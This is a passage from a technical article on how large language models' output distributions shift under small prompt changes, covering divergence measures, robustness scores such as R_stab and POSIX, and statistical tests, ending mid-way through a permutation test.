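# Distributional robustness of large language models: how output distributions shift under small changes to the prompt

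## Prompts, output distributions and the distance between them

The distributional robustness of a large language model is the degree to which the probabilities of its possible outputs stay the same when the prompt, the text it receives, changes slightly. If two people type the same question, one with a spelling mistake, a robust model gives both the same chance of getting each possible answer. In practice the chances often differ, sometimes by a lot. This matters to anyone who ranks models by test scores, because the ranking may depend on how the test's writers phrased the questions. It also matters to anyone who acts on a single answer to a single phrasing.

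Stability differs from accuracy. If the correct answer to a question is "no" and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 under every wording, the model is perfectly stable and nearly always wrong. Stability also differs from resistance to misuse, where an attacker can add whole paragraphs of instructions. The literature uses "robustness" for all three, and Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list the lack of a standard definition as one obstacle to comparing studies.

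### From a prompt to a set of probabilities

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities make up its output distribution. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

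The numbers come about in two steps. The network first turns the prompt into a hidden state, a vector of numbers held for the last token, and computes from it one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Since the denominator contains all the logits, raising one of them lowers the probability of every other token. $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives the logits behind the example as 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. A temperature of 1 produces the probabilities above. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 all four words have probabilities between 0.23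 and 0.27.

A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, stress that the network returns the same probabilities whenever the tokens, weights and numerical conditions are the same, and that randomness enters only when the decoder draws. Two runs of one prompt can therefore end in different answers even though the distribution is the same. Changing the prompt alters the distribution itself.

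To write more than one token, the decoder appends its choice to the text and the model computes a fresh distribution. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, once "all" is in place, "the" has probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the rule is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_n p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

An output distribution may range over next tokens or over whole responses. The distribution over whole responses is too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Researchers instead use next-token probabilities, questions that allow only a few answers, or repeated sampling. The choice affects the result. For example, a change to the prompt that makes "Certainly" a likelier opening than "Yes" can shift the next-token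 distribution a lot without changing the answer.

### What counts as a small change

A perturbation is a small change to a prompt. Take the prompt "Is this medicine safe for children? Answer yes or no." The usual kinds of perturbation would alter it like this:

| Kind | Change | Words edited |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "medicnie" for "medicine" | 1 |
| Spacing | two spaces after "this" | 0 |
| Format | "QUESTION:" in front | 1 |
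| Synonym | "drug" for "medicine" | 1 |
| Option order | "Answer no or yes" | 2 |
| Paraphrase | "Can children take this medicine safely?" | 6 |

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list of prompt changes, which also includes splitting and merging words, padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, and adding a persona or an emotional phrase.

The last column of the table shows why "small" needs a definition. The paraphrase takes six word edits, as many as the question has words, and asks the same thing. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" takes one edit and reverses the correct answer. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, handles this by leaving the yardstick open. The neighbourhood of a prompt $x$ is the set of all prompts within a distance $\epsilon$ of it,

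$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : d(x, x') \le \epsilon\}$$

and the researcher chooses $d$. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two equally long token sequences differ. Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, so it also covers dropped and added words. For closeness of meaning, Maloyan feeds both texts to an embedding model, which represents each text as a vector, and takes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Typical budgets are 1 to 10 edits, or 0.05 to 0.2 in semantic distance. The semantic version lets paraphrases in, at the price of depending on which embedding model does the measuring.

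Another approach uses the task, rather than a distance, to decide whether two prompts are equivalent. For Romanou and colleagues, a perturbation preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. They had a language model check samples of every kind of perturbation, and three expert annotators check the kinds most likely to do damage; 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. This result is more reassuring for exam questions than for prompts without a single correct answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that even a light rewording of a clinical case description can alter the emphasis or how reliable the patient seems. Some of the change in a model's output may then be a proper response to a real difference in the text, and it will be miscounted as instability if the neighbourhood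 of prompts is too broad.

### Three measures of distance

Let $P$ be the output distribution for the original prompt and $Q$ the one for the perturbed prompt. A divergence measures how far apart $P$ and $Q$ are, and is zero when they are identical.

Total variation distance is the easiest to interpret. It is the largest difference in probability that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event, where an event is any set of outputs ("the answer is yes", "the response mentions a doctor"). The largest gap belongs to the set of all outputs that $P$ favours over $Q$, which leads to the formula

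$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Total variation runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two distributions have no output in common. For a sense of scale, *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation of 0.45 between groups of human annotators who labelled the same speeches in fine detail, compared with 0.75 for a randomised baseline.

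Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios. It averages the logarithm of $P(y)/Q(y)$ over outputs drawn from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural; one bit is about 0.693 nats. KL is asymmetric, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes the result. It also has no upper limit, which causes problems with language models because many tokens in their vocabularies have almost no probability. If a token has probability 0.1 under one prompt and one in a billion under the other, that token alone can add about 2.7 bits.

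Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) repairs both defects by comparing each distribution with their average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit. The token that added 2.7 bits to KL adds 0.05 bits to JSD. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses JSD for this reason, to compare next-token distributions for prompts with and without information about the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases it examined, the top 20 tokens, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000, accounted for more than 90% of the JSD. These were mostly the beginnings of words tied to the user's identity.

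Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, with KL in nats, so a small KL guarantees that no event's probability changes by much. Maloyan cautions that this guarantee limits absolute change, which can be small for a rare event even when the relative change is large. If an output's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the output becomes a hundred times more likely, but total variation can be as low as 0.0099. A measure based on probability ratios is therefore better when rare outputs are the concern. Some guarantees for token sampling use Rényi divergence, which is related to KL.

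### A shift without a flip, and a flip with hardly any shift

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts whose final answer changes after a perturbation. It ignores the probabilities. Yang and colleagues show this weakness with a yes/no question on which the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The top answer is still "yes", so it does not flip, although "no" has become three times as likely. Total variation is half of 0.10 + 0.10, which is 0.10. KL is 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.15), or about 0.073 bits; in the opposite direction it is 0.101. For JSD, the average distribution is 0.90/0.10 and the divergence is about 0.021 bits.

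Now suppose that "yes" starts at 0.51 and falls to 0.49.

| Probability of "yes" | Total variation | KL (bits) | JSD (bits) | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.073 | 0.021 | no |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | yes |

Measured by JSD, the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is about 70 times as large as the fall from 0.51 to 0.49, but the flip rate records only the second. A flip mostly shows that the model was close to a tie. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives this for models compressed to save computation. When slight random noise disturbs the logits, the share of flips grows in proportion to the noise and to how often the two leading tokens are nearly tied. The argument should apply to prompts at least roughly, though a prompt edit may not affect the logits as random noise does.

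Total variation depends on temperature, so a reported divergence means little unless the temperature is reported too. At $T = 0.5$, the total variation for the confident answer shrinks from 0.10 to 0.027, while for the near-tie it doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the leading answer, and total variation becomes 1 if the answer flips and 0 if it doesn't. For answers one token long, the flip rate is therefore the average total variation at temperature zero.

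### A different subject with a similar name

Anyone who searches for "distributional robustness" will mostly find something else. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the term to the statistician Peter Huber, who used it in 1981 for methods that withstand outliers in data. Distributionally robust optimisation deals with decisions whose outcome depends on uncertain data $Z$, when even the probability distribution $D$ of that data is uncertain. It looks for the decision $a$ with the smallest expected loss $\ell$ under the worst distribution in a set $\mathcal{D}$ of plausible ones:

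$$\inf_{a} \; \sup_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D}\,[\ell(a, Z)]$$

The founding example of distributional robustness is Herbert Scarf's 1958 newsvendor problem. The newsvendor knows only the mean and variance of demand, and orders the amount of stock that does best under the least favourable demand distribution with that mean and variance. In machine learning, the uncertain distribution is usually that of the inputs. For example, in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) train networks to keep the expected loss low on every data distribution close to that of the training data.

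Distributionally robust optimisation aims to protect performance when the distribution of inputs changes. Studies of output distributions change a single input and measure how the distribution of possible outputs shifts, which requires no correct answer or loss function. The two are easy to confuse when the inputs are prompts. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) applies distributionally robust optimisation to instructions, searching for the one with the best worst-case accuracy as the mix of evaluation data shifts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses KL and JSD to compare populations of user prompts, not outputs. *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* measures the smallest change in the data that lowers performance by a given amount.

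### From lost accuracy to moved probability

Early work measured prompt brittleness by counting mistakes. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2023) used search algorithms to look for damaging changes to a prompt at four levels: misspelt characters, substituted words, irrelevant sentences added at the end, and wordings translated from other languages. It produced 4,788 such prompts for 8 tasks and 13 datasets, and recorded how far performance fell. Word substitutions did the most harm. The paper's text gives their average drop as 39%, although its results for the two word-level methods average 31% and 33%. The drop also varied between models, from 8% for GPT-4 to 69% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time. These models are now several generations old and the edits were deliberately harmful, so the figures are poor evidence about the effect of ordinary typos today.

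Romanou and colleagues still use the older scoring method, marking each response as correct or incorrect. Accuracy is the right measure of how useful a model is, but it misses much of the instability in its responses. It stays the same when a response changes from one wrong answer to another, or when a perturbation makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct. Flip rate detects both cases but, as the yes/no example shows, misses any shift too small to change the most probable answer. By 2024 some researchers were comparing the probabilities themselves. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) averages a model's predicted class probabilities over several wordings of a prompt and uses total variation to compare the averages for different samples of the same class.

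An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how much the finer measure adds. They gave the model Qwen3-32B short biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gendered words, and asked for the person's profession. The swap raised the flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points compared with harmless paraphrasing. But changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logit of "professor" minus that of "nurse") by about half a unit on average. The logits were so widely spread that a shift of this size rarely changed which profession scored higher. In simulations with a known true effect, JSD reliably detected moderate effects, while tests on the flip rate detected them hardly more often than their 5% false-alarm rate.

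Divergences are harder to obtain than flip rate because they require token probabilities. Yang and colleagues note that these are unavailable for some commercial models, such as Anthropic's Claude, and next-token probabilities alone mean little for open-ended text. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of how models answer physics questions under different renderings, lists two substitutes, which are restricting the probabilities to a fixed vocabulary of answers and sampling the model many times. Both add computation and approximation error. Flip rate needs only the text of the answers, but it depends on the decoder's settings and on the program that extracts an answer from the text. Changing either can produce flips even when the model's probabilities do not change.

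## Turning divergence into a robustness score

A divergence compares the output distributions for one pair of prompts. To judge whether one model is more robust than another, a researcher has to combine the divergences for many pairs of prompts, and for responses many tokens long, into a single number. Maloyan proposes a score, $R_{stab}$, that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that no perturbation in the neighbourhood changes the output distribution.

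### From one pair of prompts to a score

The model first answers an unperturbed prompt $x$ by greedy decoding, and this answer, $y^* = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, becomes the reference response. At each step $t$, the researcher runs the model on $x$ followed by the first $t-1$ tokens of the reference, then on a perturbed prompt $x'$ followed by the same tokens. Each run gives a next-token distribution. This method is called teacher forcing because the model must continue the reference text even where it would have written something else. Since the response so far is the same in both runs, any difference between the two distributions comes from the prompt.

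The next step is to average the divergence $D$ over the $T$ positions:

$$D_T(x,x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t}),\; p(\cdot \mid x', y^*_{<t})\big)$$

where $y^*_{<t}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $t$. Of all the perturbed prompts in the neighbourhood $B_\epsilon(x)$, only the one with the largest $D_T$ counts. Dividing by $C_{max}$, the largest value $D$ can take, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The last step averages over prompts:

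$$R_{stab}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[1 - \sup_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{D_T(x,x')}{C_{max}}\right]$$

Suppose a reference response has four tokens, and one perturbation produces JSDs of 0.30, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02 bits at the four positions. The perturbation's $D_T$ is the mean of these values, 0.10. If the only other perturbations in the neighbourhood have a $D_T$ of 0.04 and 0.22, the worst case is 0.22 and the prompt scores 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. If the only other prompt scores 0.96, the model's $R_{stab}$ is the mean of the two scores, 0.87.

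Maloyan defines a counterpart for final decisions:

$$R_{class}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[1 - \sup_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathbb{I}\{h(x) \neq h(x')\}\right]$$

Here $h$ is the model together with a fixed rule for turning its probabilities into one answer, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. $R_{class}$ is therefore the share of prompts whose answer stays the same under every perturbation in the neighbourhood. A high $R_{class}$ is a much stricter requirement than a low flip rate. If every prompt has 20 perturbations and exactly one of them changes the answer, the flip rate is 5% and $R_{class}$ is 0.

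Neither score limits the other. The two yes/no questions from the previous section show why, if each answer is one token long and the change shown is the worst in the neighbourhood:

| Probability of "yes" | $R_{stab}$ | $R_{class}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | 0.979 | 1 |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | 0.9997 | 0 |

### Choices that change the number

Maloyan warns that $R_{stab}$ depends on the protocol, so researchers can compare two models only if they measure both in the same way. Choosing the divergence is the easiest part. KL has no upper limit to use as $C_{max}$, so Maloyan uses JSD. The maximum JSD is 1 in bits but about 0.693 in nats, so computing it in nats without rescaling would give a model with completely disjoint distributions a score of 0.307 instead of 0.

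The choice of reference response can bias the score. The reference could be a correct answer written by a person, but the model might never produce that text, and its probabilities along the text would then be weak evidence of its normal behaviour. Using the model's own greedy answer avoids this problem, but each model is then tested on a different text, and a long reference full of predictable words can raise a score.

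The measure also depends on which response serves as the reference. $D_T(x,x')$ follows the response to $x$, while $D_T(x',x)$ follows the response to $x'$, and the two usually differ even though JSD itself is symmetric. Suppose the original prompt gets the response "No." and a paraphrase gets a long answer that begins "It depends on the dose". After "No.", both prompts probably make the end of the response almost certain, so the two distributions can differ little from there. The longer answer has dozens of positions at which they could differ. Maloyan keeps the asymmetry on purpose, because the score should measure departure from the model's behaviour on the original prompt. Averaging the two directions gives a symmetric measure.

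A worst-case score also depends on whether the worst case is taken before or after averaging over examples. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models on several prompt templates per dataset and compared two ways of measuring the gap between the best and worst template. The first finds the gap for each example and then averages over examples. The second averages each template's results over examples and then finds the gap. The second gap can never be larger, since the maximum of averages is at most the average of maxima. It was on average 54% smaller, because different examples had different worst templates. These gaps measure differences in correctness, but the same arithmetic applies to divergences. $R_{stab}$ takes the worst case for each prompt before averaging, so it accounts for prompts being most sensitive to different changes.

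A larger neighbourhood can lower the score but never raise it, because the worst case in it is at least as bad. The neighbourhood also grows quickly with edit distance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about two million neighbours at an edit distance of one and on the order of a trillion within a distance of two.

Some of those neighbours have a different meaning. For example, replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in the medicine question reverses a good model's answer. If neighbours are chosen by edit distance alone, this correct response counts as the worst case and lowers $R_{stab}$, while a model whose output doesn't depend on the prompt gets a perfect 1. For the score to measure robustness, the researcher has to remove the meaning-changing edits first, by hand or with a check like the one Romanou and colleagues used.

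### Earlier scores

Three scores from 2024 made these choices differently. The closest to $R_{stab}$ is POSIX, a "prompt sensitivity index" that Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, built from the probabilities of whole responses. Given $N$ versions $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of a prompt and the response $y_j$ that the model gives to each, it is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{\big|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\big|}{L_j}$$

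where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in $y_j$. Each response in turn serves as the reference, so the index has no preferred direction. It averages over all pairs where $R_{stab}$ takes the worst case, and it has no upper limit. It also uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the response, which makes it cheaper per position but lets changes cancel: if a new wording makes one token twice as likely and another half as likely, the logarithms add up to zero. JSD is never negative, so nothing cancels in $D_T$.

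Chatterjee and colleagues computed the index for eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions, it was 0.083 for spelling errors, 0.160 for paraphrases and 1.12 for changes of template. With natural logarithms, 1.12 corresponds to every token of the response becoming about three times as likely or a third as likely. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases usually had the largest effect. Adding one solved example to the prompt cut the index for template changes from 1.22 to 0.20 for Mistral-7B, but only from 1.46 to 1.39 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompt versions, and the 21 versions in each set require 420.

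PromptSensiScore measures how much the scores of a model's responses vary across versions of a prompt, rather than how much the responses themselves vary. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, gave a model 12 versions of each question, scored each response, and averaged the absolute difference in score over all 66 pairs. On a question with a right answer, where each response scores 1 or 0, a model that gets 11 of the 12 versions right has a PromptSensiScore of 11/66, or 0.17. One that gets six right has the maximum, 36/66, or 0.55. A model that is wrong every time has a PromptSensiScore of 0, even if it gives 12 different wrong answers. Zhuo and colleagues treat an average below 0.1 as high robustness. They also found that models were less sensitive where they were more confident, which fits the argument that answers flip when the top options are nearly tied.

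Sadrieh partly fixes the problem with consistent failures by leaving out questions that the model answers wrongly under every template, but the result still measures unstable performance.

*What Did I Do Wrong?*, by Federico Errica and colleagues, defines two scores for classification tasks, both computed from class probabilities averaged over different wordings of the prompt. Sensitivity is the entropy of the average divided by its maximum possible value, $\ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. Consistency is 1 minus the total variation distance between the averages for two inputs of the same class. It measures whether rewording causes the same mistakes throughout a class. With 30 wordings, Mixtral-8x7B had a sensitivity of 0.203 on a three-class dataset, and adding descriptions of the classes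 to the prompt reduced it to 0.013.

Sensitivity has an exact relation to JSD, which also exposes a weakness. The entropy of an average equals the average entropy plus the JSD among the distributions, in its version for more than two:

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{Q}\sum_q P_q\Big) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_q H(P_q) + \mathrm{JSD}(P_1, \dots, P_Q)$$

Only the last term measures how much the output distribution changes between wordings. A model that gives two classes 50% each under every wording has the maximum sensitivity of 1, even though its distribution never changes. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they set the temperature to zero, where each wording yields a single class and the average entropy is zero. Anyone who applies the formula to probabilities at a higher temperature should subtract the first term.

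Averaging over pairs is still in use. *Confidence Without Cause* uses a drop in log-probability as its main measure, but its secondary checks include mean pairwise JSD and the flip rate over the six possible pairs of four versions of a physics question.

### Small shifts over many tokens

Both $R_{stab}$ and POSIX divide by the length of the response, which makes short and long responses comparable. But a response of 100 tokens might be affected by the perturbation at only one position, where the next word is either "safe" or "unsafe". If the two distributions at that position barely overlap, JSD there is nearly 1 bit, but $D_T$ is only about 0.01, so the prompt scores 0.99 even though the two users get opposite advice. Reporting the maximum over positions alongside the mean would reveal the problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) defines both the mean and the maximum, though for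 interventions inside a model rather than changes to a prompt.

Averaging earlier can lose even more information. PPCL, a training method that Sadrieh tests, averages the next-token distributions over the response before computing JSD. If the model puts all the probability on "yes" at the first position and "no" at the second under one prompt, and does the reverse under the other, the averages are identical and the JSD is 0, whereas $D_T$ would be 1.

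Teacher forcing can also understate how far responses diverge. When a model writes freely, an early difference in wording changes the text it continues from, and later differences build on it. Under teacher forcing, the model continues from the same reference text at every step for both versions of the prompt, so differences can't build up this way. Sadrieh calls JSD measured this way an "optimistic proxy" and pairs it with the distribution of the first response token, which needs no reference but shows only whether the responses begin alike.

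The chain rule for KL describes what happens over a whole response. Let $P_x$ be the distribution over whole responses to $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_x \,\|\, P_{x'}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P_x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x', y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) repeatedly applies the two-variable chain rule for KL divergence from Cover and Thomas's information theory textbook. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows why the rule holds for whole responses. The probability of a response is a product, so the logarithm of the ratio between two such probabilities is a sum with one term per token. The term for token $t$ does not depend on later tokens, whose probabilities sum to 1, so they drop out of the average. Each step therefore contributes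 the KL between two next-token distributions, averaged over the possible preceding texts. The rule also holds for responses of random length, as stated in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025).

The chain rule sums the divergences per token, whereas $D_T$ averages them, so a constant divergence per token gives a total that grows with length. The chain rule also covers every text that the model might have written so far, weighted by its probability, while $D_T$ follows only the greedy response. According to *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models*, the sum along a single sampled text approximates the total for long texts, but a greedy response isn't a sample. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.95 at every step, a sampled response of 100 tokens follows the greedy path to the end with a probability of $0.95^{100}$, about 0.006. In that case, almost all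 responses that users receive at a temperature of 1 depart from the path on which $D_T$ is measured. The JSDs per token also can't simply be added up, since the JSD for a whole response never exceeds 1 bit, however long the response is.

Total variation shows how far small shifts can accumulate. Suppose that the total variation between the two next-token distributions is at most 0.01 at every step, whatever the text so far. It is then possible to pair the random draws for the two prompts so that, as long as the texts have matched, the next tokens match with a probability of at least 0.99. All 100 tokens match with a probability of at least $0.99^{100}$, or 0.366. The distance between the distributions of whole responses is therefore at most

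$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

This limit can be reached. Suppose the original prompt gives one token a probability of 1 at every step, and the perturbed prompt gives it 0.99. The original prompt always produces the same response, and the perturbed one produces it only 37% of the time. The JSD at each step is about 0.005 bits, so if this is the worst perturbation, the prompt scores 0.995 on $R_{stab}$ even though the total variation between the response distributions is 0.63.

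*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026), which is about approximating a distribution rather than rewording a prompt, derives a simpler limit by exchanging one step at a time. The total distance is at most the sum of the expected distances per step. For 10 tokens this gives 0.10, close to the 0.096 from the product. For 100 tokens it gives 1, the largest possible distance, so the limit is uninformative.

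The 0.63 is an upper bound, and many shifts stay well below it. If the KL at each step is at most 0.0002 nats for every possible preceding text, Pinsker's inequality again limits the total variation per step to 0.01. But the chain rule limits the KL of the whole response to 0.02 nats, and hence its total variation to 0.10. In the example that reaches 0.63, the KL per step is about 50 times larger, because the perturbed prompt allows a token that the original rules out. The total variation per step is therefore not enough to predict the total variation of a long response.

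### What the score implies about defences

Maloyan shows that $R_{stab}$ and $R_{class}$ are monotone, meaning that neither score falls when someone strengthens a model's defence against perturbations. This follows directly from the definition of a stronger defence, which requires that the defence not increase the worst-case divergence for any prompt (or, for $R_{class}$, not create a new flip). The average over prompts therefore cannot rise, so the score cannot fall. Maloyan presents monotonicity as a check on the definition, not as a theorem about real defences.

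Real defences can fail the condition. For example, a filter might refuse prompts containing misspelt drug names because people use misspellings to get round other safeguards. The original prompt then gets an answer, while the version with a typo gets a refusal. The filter may make the system safer, but it creates a large divergence where there may have been almost none, so $R_{stab}$ falls. A defence that reduces divergence for most prompts but increases it for a few is not "stronger" in this sense either, and it could raise or lower the score.

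A second result has more content. Let $V(h)$ be the probability that an attack produces an undesirable answer. If every attack stays within the neighbourhood, and the unperturbed prompts never lead to undesirable answers, then

$$V(h) \le 1 - R_{class}(h)$$

If unperturbed prompts never lead to undesirable answers, a perturbation can cause one only by changing the answer. At least one perturbation can change the answer for a share $1 - R_{class}$ of prompts, so the probability of an undesirable answer is at most $1 - R_{class}$. If unperturbed prompts lead to undesirable answers with probability $\beta$, this limit rises to $1 - R_{class} + \beta$.

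This bound does not apply to $R_{stab}$, and Maloyan leaves a bound for that score as an open problem. Under greedy decoding, substituting $R_{stab}$ into the same formula gives a false statement. In the near-tie above, a move from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer from "yes" to "no". If "no" is the undesirable answer and an attacker always uses this perturbation, the vulnerability is 1, while $1 - R_{stab}$ is 0.0003. For sampled responses, Pinsker's inequality could limit the change, but it requires the KL between whole responses, which an average along one reference path does not provide. A high $R_{stab}$ therefore guarantees nothing about decisions. Guarantees require proofs that cover the whole neighbourhood, which a later section discusses.

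### A first measurement

Maloyan tested the two scores on only one model, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The experiment used 20 prompts, each with five perturbations that inserted words, reordered words or altered punctuation, at an edit distance of 1 or 2. The model answered by greedy decoding, and its interface returned the 20 most probable tokens at each position.

| Quantity | Result |
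|---|---|
| $R_{stab}$, mean over prompts | 0.115 |
| $R_{stab}$, standard deviation over prompts | 0.139 |
| $R_{stab}$, lowest and highest prompt | 0.005 and 0.540 |
| $R_{class}$ | 0.050 |

At face value these are alarming numbers. In 95 of 100 cases a trivial edit changed the text of the response, and the average worst-case divergence was 88.5% of the maximum. Both figures have a duller explanation. The experiment counted any change in the full response as a change of decision, so one different word in an otherwise identical answer was enough. (It also counted individual perturbations where the definition of $R_{class}$ requires all five to leave the response unchanged, so the score as defined could be even lower.)

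More seriously, the measurement did not use teacher forcing. The model wrote a separate response to each prompt, and Maloyan compared the distributions position by position. If one response begins "No, it is not safe" and the other "No, this medicine is not safe", the texts are misaligned from the third word on, and the comparison is between probabilities for different parts of the sentence. JSD will then be close to its maximum even when the two responses agree in substance. The figure of 0.115 is probably much lower than teacher forcing would have given.

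Using only 20 tokens adds an error whose direction is less clear. Maloyan expects the missing tokens to make the divergence too small, which is right if they are all grouped into a single remainder category. But if a token missing from one list is assigned zero probability there, the divergence can also be too large. The error from missing tokens is probably the smaller problem, since *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* found that 20 tokens accounted for most of the JSD in the cases examined.

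Five perturbations cannot establish a worst case either. The largest of five divergences is a lower bound on the largest in the neighbourhood, so small samples make a model look steadier than it is. If 1% of the perturbations cause a severe shift, five random draws miss all of them with probability $0.99^5$, or about 95%. Finding at least one with 95% probability takes 299 draws. If only one edit in two million is harmful, any practical random sample will almost certainly miss it, and no number of harmless results can rule it out unless we assume something about how the model behaves between the tested prompts.

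Maloyan tested whether $R_{stab}$ is at least as high as $R_{class}$ and concludes that the results are consistent with this. The inequality does not hold in general, since the confident answer whose probability fell from 0.95 to 0.85 has an $R_{stab}$ of 0.979 and an $R_{class}$ of 1. It may still hold for typical long responses, where some change of wording is nearly inevitable, but the experiment used only 20 prompts. Their spread implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.18 for the mean $R_{stab}$, and the measured $R_{class}$ is at the lower end of that interval. The experiment ran each original and each perturbed prompt once, for a total of 120 model calls. It never repeated an unchanged prompt, so there is no null baseline to show how much of the change would have occurred without any edit.

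## Telling a real shift from sampling noise and general sensitivity to wording

A null baseline is the amount of output change to expect when nothing that matters has changed. Without it, even a large divergence is hard to interpret. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 under two different wordings, one answer sampled from each prompt will disagree with the other 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the wording has no effect.

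Besides sampling, almost any rewording can change a model's output, so swapping a patient's gender in the prompt may alter the answer for reasons that have little to do with gender. Hardware arithmetic can also vary between two runs of the same prompt and change the output.

### Comparing sampled responses

Some commercial models return only text, so a researcher has to compare samples. Counting the answers is enough for yes/no questions, but it fails for longer text. If one prompt produces 20 paragraph-long responses and then 20 more, probably no two are identical. The JSD between the two sets would then be 1 bit, its maximum, even though all 40 responses came from the same distribution.

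Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, avoid this problem by comparing the meanings of responses. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, begins with $k$ sampled responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to the original prompt and $k$ responses $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$ to the perturbed one. The similarity $s$ of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their embedding vectors. The researcher collects the similarities in two sets:

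$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j) : 1 \le i, j \le k\}$$

$P_0$ shows how much the responses to the original prompt vary among themselves, and $P_1$ how closely they resemble the responses to the perturbed prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, $P_0$ contains 190 similarities and $P_1$ contains 400. If the edit has no effect, the two sets should look alike. The JSD between them, $T$, measures how much they differ. (In practice this means sorting the similarities into bins, since two sets of decimals rarely share an exact value.)

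Some difference will arise by chance, and a permutation test estimates how much. If the edit has no effect, it makes no difference which prompt each of the $2k$ responses came from. The researcher therefore shuffles the responses, deals them into two new groups of $k$, and computes $T$ again. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

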